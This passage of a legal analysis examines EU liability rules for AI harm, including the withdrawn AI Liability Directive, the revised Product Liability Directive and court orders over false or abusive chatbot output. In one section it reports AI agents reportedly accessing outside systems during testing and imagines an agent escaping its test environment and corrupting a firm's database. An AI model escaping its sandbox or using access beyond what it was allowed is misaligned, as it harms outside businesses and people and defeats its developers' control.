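The first facts are hard to get. Samira knows her own score but not the error rate for other people. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to be told who had got the job and why, though a court could take into account the employer's refusal to give any information. Equality bodies can sometimes do better. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal prohibited the lender Svea Ekonomi from using a scoring method that relied on sex, language, age and place of residence, and backed the ban with a conditional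 fine of €100,000. The man who had been refused credit got no compensation from that decision.

The AI Act gives individuals two rights, but neither provides compensation. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer of certain high-risk systems to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Credit scoring is covered, so Samira could ask her bank for an explanation and use it in a claim under tort law or the GDPR.

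The general start date for both articles was 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027. The complaint right doesn't depend on those rules. However, a bank asked for an explanation could argue that the Act does not yet classify its system as high-risk, so claimants seeking one are safer relying on the GDPR until December 2027.

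### Orders to stop false or abusive output

Courts have been quicker to stop harmful AI output than to award money for it. In February 2024, the regional court in Kiel ordered the operator of an automated company-information service to stop spreading a false report that a business faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court did not accept automation as an excuse. The business did not receive compensation for lost trade.

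The Hamburg regional court reached a similar result on 23 September 2025. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted on X that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI offered no evidence to the contrary. In LG Hamburg (2025), the court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. It issued an interim order for xAI to stop making the statement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Campact received no damages, and any fine would go to the state.

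Then, in June 2026, a Munich court issued an interim order against Google, whose AI summaries had wrongly linked two publishing companies to fraud and subscription scams (MLex, *Google found liable for defamatory claims generated by AI Overview in Germany*, 2026).

The Amsterdam district court went furthest when, on 26 March 2026, it prohibited Grok from generating or distributing in the Netherlands images that undress people without their explicit permission (Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026)). The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each of three companies, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026). Under Dutch law, penalties go to the party that won the order, here the anti-abuse organisation Offlimits. A woman whose picture Grok had already altered would still have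 to bring her own claim for compensation.

This pattern has a legal reason. In Germany, a claimant who wants a court order to stop an interference has to show that it is unlawful and threatens to continue, but doesn't have to prove fault or the amount of the loss. A claim for damages under section 823 requires both. The orders still make a later damages claim easier, because it is now hard for an operator to argue that the AI system made the statement and nobody is responsible.

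### Harm from AI agents under test

The autumn 2026 debate arose from incidents in which AI agents accessed outside systems during testing. According to Jahangir, the incidents reportedly involved OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission is looking into them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, said in the same interview that several MEPs see gaps in the law here that leave the public and European businesses without full protection.

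Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and corrupts a furniture maker's order database. The firm spends €50,000 on repairs and loses €200,000 in sales. Because the firm is a company, it could not claim under the revised Product Liability Directive even if the agent had already been on sale.

That the agent was never released matters more to individuals. If it deletes someone's family photos, the revised PLD covers that kind of damage. But under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A test run in a developer's Paris office might count. If the developer ran the test in California, the victim would have to make the weak argument that the agent's activity on a European computer was a use in the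 EU.

National tort law does not require a product to have been released, so the furniture maker can claim even though the agent has not been. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies, wherever the developer ran the test. French law would therefore normally apply to a firm with its own servers in Lyon. If the data are stored in a cloud centre abroad, the parties may disagree about where the damage occurred.

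In France, the firm could claim the whole €250,000 under Article 1240 if it proves that the developer was careless, for instance by giving the agent internet access without adequate safeguards. It might not need to prove carelessness, because Article 1242 makes whoever controls a thing strictly liable for the damage it causes, and a developer testing an AI system has about as much control over it as anyone could. However, it is unsettled whether software counts as a "thing" under Article 1242.

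In Germany the result depends on whether the agent corrupted data or only copied it. Courts have treated the corruption of data on a firm's own disks as damage to property, so the firm could recover the cost of repairs and the resulting lost sales if the developer was negligent. If the agent only copied files and the firm spent €50,000 on investigators, no property was damaged. The firm could try section 823(2) together with the criminal offences for hacking, but these require intent, and a developer that secured its test badly did not intend a break-in. German courts also protect established businesses against interference, but only if it is aimed at the business. The firm might well have to bear the €50,000 itself.

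Either way, the firm has to find out whose agent it was and how the developer had set up the test. A published incident report would provide much of this information. Without one, the firm needs evidence held by the developer, and it can't use the disclosure rules in the revised PLD to get it. If the firm wins and the developer has no assets in Europe, the firm would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

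## What the withdrawn directive would have changed

The European Commission drafted the AILD mainly for people who, like Samira and the furniture maker, need evidence that someone else holds. The *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), COM(2022) 496, deals with access to evidence in Article 3 and causation in Article 4. Most of the other seven articles contain definitions, limits and deadlines.

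### Access to evidence

Article 3 covered only high-risk AI systems. It would have let a court order the provider or deployer ("user" in the 2022 text) to disclose relevant evidence about a specific system suspected of having caused damage. The order would have had to be necessary and proportionate, and the court could have protected trade secrets.

The directive would also have let people who had not yet sued ask a court to order a company to disclose evidence, if the company had refused their request for it and they had enough facts to make a claim plausible. During a lawsuit, the court could have ordered disclosure from a company that was not being sued, once the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. The revised PLD does not provide for either kind of order.

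If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could disprove it. Refusing a request from the claimant before any court was involved would not have led to this presumption (recital 17).

### The link between fault and output

Causation in an AI case has two parts. The company's fault has to have affected what the system did, and what the system did has to have caused the damage. Under Article 4, courts would have presumed the link between the fault and the system's output if three conditions were met:

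- The defendant was at fault, because it broke a duty under EU or national law that is directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The claimant had to prove this unless the court presumed it under Article 3.
- It was reasonably likely that the fault influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one.
- The claimant proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

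Suppose the delivery company from the earlier example has to keep its robot out of cycle lanes but fails to set the boundary, and the robot knocks down a cyclist in one. Recital 25 gives a similar example of damage occurring outside the area where a system should have been operating. The cyclist would not have to explain how the missing boundary led the software to steer into the lane. If the company had merely failed to register the robot with an authority, the presumption would not apply, because the missing registration is unlikely to have affected the steering.

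The company could rebut the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the accident, for instance because the robot's map didn't show that lane and a boundary would have made no difference.

Article 4 would have set a stricter test for fault when the defendant was the provider of a high-risk system. The claimant would have had to show a breach of one of five groups of AI Act requirements: training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction of problems. The presumption also would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to disclose evidence.

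If the system was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link. People using AI privately would have been mostly exempt, unless they had materially interfered with how the system operated.

### Samira's claim under the AILD

Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so Samira could have used Article 3 against the German credit agency that confused her with her namesake. The GDPR already gives her access to her own data, but not to the agency's tests of how often its system merges different people's records. A court could have ordered the agency to produce those tests. This would have been a real improvement in Germany, but would have mattered less in France, where a judge can already order evidence to be secured before a lawsuit and may draw conclusions from a party's refusal to cooperate.

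Samira would need those tests because one mixed-up file doesn't prove that the whole system lacked an appropriate level of accuracy, but results showing that it regularly ignores dates of birth might. If the agency disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the agency had broken the accuracy requirement, and would probably then presume that this breach caused her bad score.

She would still have to prove that the bank refused her because of the score, and that she would otherwise have got the cheaper loan. Claimants against Schufa have struggled to prove much the same thing, and Article 4 would not have made this easier to prove.

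Recital 15 might even have excluded her case. It says there is no need to cover damage caused by a human decision when the AI system only provided information or advice. If the bank's software automatically rejected everyone below a certain score, Samira would be covered. If an employee weighed the score against her income and then refused, she probably would not. The Commission reasoned that AI advice does not make a human decision harder to trace. That is doubtful here, because the error inside the score may be hard to trace even when the employee's reasoning is clear.

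Even if Samira proved everything, national law would still decide which losses can be compensated (recitals 10 and 22). Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code would exclude her €8,000 loss, so she would again depend on the special rules in sections 823(2) and 824 or on the GDPR.

In France, Samira would sue the bank. If the bank bought its scoring system from another company, it would be a deployer. Under the AILD, one way to show a deployer's fault was to prove that it had fed the system irrelevant data. Another woman's debts seem irrelevant to Samira's score, though the bank could reply that debts are relevant to a credit score and only the name was wrong. The AILD would not have changed Samira's compensation for the lost chance of a loan.

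| What Samira needs | Without the AILD | With the AILD |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the system | Her own data in both countries; a court order before suing in France | A court order before suing in both countries |
| Proof of fault | She proves it in tort law; the GDPR is easier | The same, unless the defendant disobeys a disclosure order |
| Proof that the fault affected the score | She proves it | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely |
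| Proof that the score cost her the loan | She proves it | She proves it |
| A rule that covers lost money | Special cases in Germany, general rule in France | No change |

The AILD would also have come too late for anyone harmed so far. Member states would have had two years to transpose it, and it would have covered only damage that occurred after that. If the EU had adopted it in February 2025 instead of announcing its withdrawal, it would have started to apply in about March 2027. The AI Act's main duties for credit scoring now start in December 2027, so until then claimants would have had little basis for alleging a breach.

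### Where the AILD would have helped more

The case of the child whose tumour the skin cancer app missed fits Article 4 better, because ignoring the instructions was one of the listed breaches for deployers of high-risk systems. But if a doctor looked at the app's result before sending her home, the clinic could have relied on recital 15.

The AILD would also have given the furniture maker some help because, unlike the revised PLD, it covered companies and every kind of loss that national law recognises. An AI agent under test is probably not a high-risk system, so the firm could not have used Article 3 to get the developer's logs. It could still have asked for the presumption in Article 4. If the firm had proved that the developer carelessly gave the agent internet access without safeguards, and the court had found the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court could have presumed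 that this carelessness led to the break-in, without anyone having to reconstruct why the agent chose that database.

It was less certain which breaches of AI Act duties would count as fault. The European Commission's *Commission Services considerations on the possible substantive amendments to the AILD* (2024), a staff note for national governments, did not settle this for several duties, including a deployer's duty to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system and the duty to assess a credit-scoring system's impact on fundamental rights. The note describes the duties on makers of general-purpose models as protecting society rather than addressing individual harm, which suggests that the furniture maker would have done better to rely on an ordinary national duty of care.

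### What Parliament's two studies recommended

The Commission's impact assessment compared easing the burden of proof with a stronger option that also added strict liability and compulsory insurance for certain risky uses of AI. The Commission chose the first option and planned to review the case for strict liability five years after the transposition deadline, partly because the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely available.

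At the request of Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, Hacker (2024) reviewed that assessment in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*. He found that the Commission had not fully explored the options and, in particular, had cut short the cost-benefit analysis of strict liability. He recommended extending the AILD to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and discussed a mix of fault-based and strict liability. He preferred a regulation on software liability because it would prevent market fragmentation.

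Some of the study's proposals would have helped Samira more than Articles 3 and 4. The harms to be covered included discrimination and pure economic loss, according to Inside Privacy's *The EU considers changing the EU AI Liability Directive*. A rule on pure economic loss would have removed her main difficulty in German tort law.

The committee's next study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), was much more critical of the AILD. It analysed the directive's text and worked through examples, then compared four policy options by their effect on national law, their efficiency and their impact on innovation. It is a legal argument and contains no new data on victims or lawsuits.

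For example, if a partly self-driving car left the road and hit a parked vehicle, the parked vehicle's owner would have had to show that the AI system's output caused the damage. If the whole car counted as the AI system, this would have been easy, and the rule would have come close to strict liability. If the owner had to show that the software rather than the driver steered off the road, they would have had to prove the hardest part of the case without the presumption's help. Bertolini expected courts to disagree about which reading was right, and the directive's text doesn't settle it.

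Breaches of duties that are not specific to AI could also have triggered the presumption, although Bertolini argued otherwise. Article 4 refers to duties under EU or national law, and recital 24 mentions traffic rules that apply whether or not anyone uses AI. For providers of high-risk systems, however, the directive did limit the presumption to breaches of AI Act duties.

The study also predicted that claimants would ignore the AILD because it offered little for the effort. As a precedent, it cited a 2018 evaluation of the 1985 product liability directive, which found that claimants preferred national contract or tort law in 20% of the cases where they could have used the directive. The comparison is loose because a product liability claim is a separate alternative to a claim under national tort law, whereas the AILD's presumptions would have been available within an ordinary national claim.

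The study ranked keeping the AILD unchanged last of four options, below withdrawing it, so it supports critics of the withdrawal less than its call for EU legislation suggests. Bertolini feared that a weak directive would hinder a better one. That is possible, but the AILD also required the Commission to reconsider strict liability, so it might equally have led to a better one.

Bertolini's preferred option was strict liability for high-risk systems, ideally in a regulation. The victim would sue a single operator, the party that controls the system and profits from it. The operator could escape liability only by proving force majeure, or perhaps total recklessness by the victim. After compensating the victim, it could recover money from other companies in the supply chain. It would insure itself and pass the cost on through its prices. The single-operator proposal is not entirely firm, since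 the study also suggests making both the provider and the deployer liable, to match the AI Act's terms.

This model suits a car crash or a failed prosthesis. The victim would not have to show any fault or defect, and no type of damage would be excluded. It is harder to apply to Samira's loan. An applicant also loses money when a bank refuses to lend because of an accurate score, and few people would expect the bank to compensate everyone it turns down. A strict liability rule would therefore have to define which refusals are wrongful, and that brings back much of the argument about whether someone made a mistake.

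### Would the AILD have ended the patchwork?

Voss and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, argued that having 27 separate national liability laws harms both victims and firms. The European Commission had made the same case in 2022, citing an economic study by the consultancy Deloitte. It estimated that targeted harmonisation would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7%, and that the AILD would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. These forecasts assumed that the AILD would make the national laws more alike.

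The directive would have harmonised national liability rules only to a limited extent. Article 1(4) would have let member states keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants, including strict liability and a full reversal of the burden of proof. National law would still have governed the definition of fault, which losses were recoverable, how damages were calculated and the time limits for claims. A company selling the same scoring system in Germany and France would still have needed advice on both laws. For firms, therefore, the fact that the directive set only minimum rules is a strong reply to the claim that it would have harmonised the law.

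The argument against having 27 different tort laws is weaker for victims. Samira has to deal with only one, though it may be unfavourable. A minimum standard helps people in that position because it improves the weakest laws and leaves the better ones alone. The AILD would have set such a standard for access to evidence, where German claimants are worse off than French ones, but not for pure economic loss, where the difference between the two countries matters far more to Samira.

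### Are member states filling the gap?

The Commission warned in 2022 that governments would act on their own if the EU did not, citing plans to clarify liability in the AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal. Bertolini's main example of a law already in force is Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving, which allows driverless cars on approved routes. German law already makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable for injuries and property damage the vehicle causes in operation. Someone hit by a driverless car there therefore has a better claim than the AILD would have given them, but these German laws don't help people harmed by other kinds of AI.

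Italy has come closer to a general substitute. Its AI law, Law 132 of 23 September 2025, took effect that October and gave the government twelve months to issue decrees on the unlawful development and use of AI. For civil liability, Article 24 calls for measures to protect injured people, including special rules on the burden of proof that take account of the AI Act's risk categories. This is very close to the AILD's purpose, and a decree could go further by reversing the burden. But the mandate alone doesn't change who has to prove what in court, and the government decides how much to help claimants.

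Italian claimants may not always need a decree. Under Article 2050 of the Civil Code, anyone who harms others through a dangerous activity is liable unless they prove they took all suitable measures to avoid the damage. Until 2018, Italy's data protection code expressly applied that rule to the processing of personal data, so the rule would have covered a credit agency that merged two women's files.
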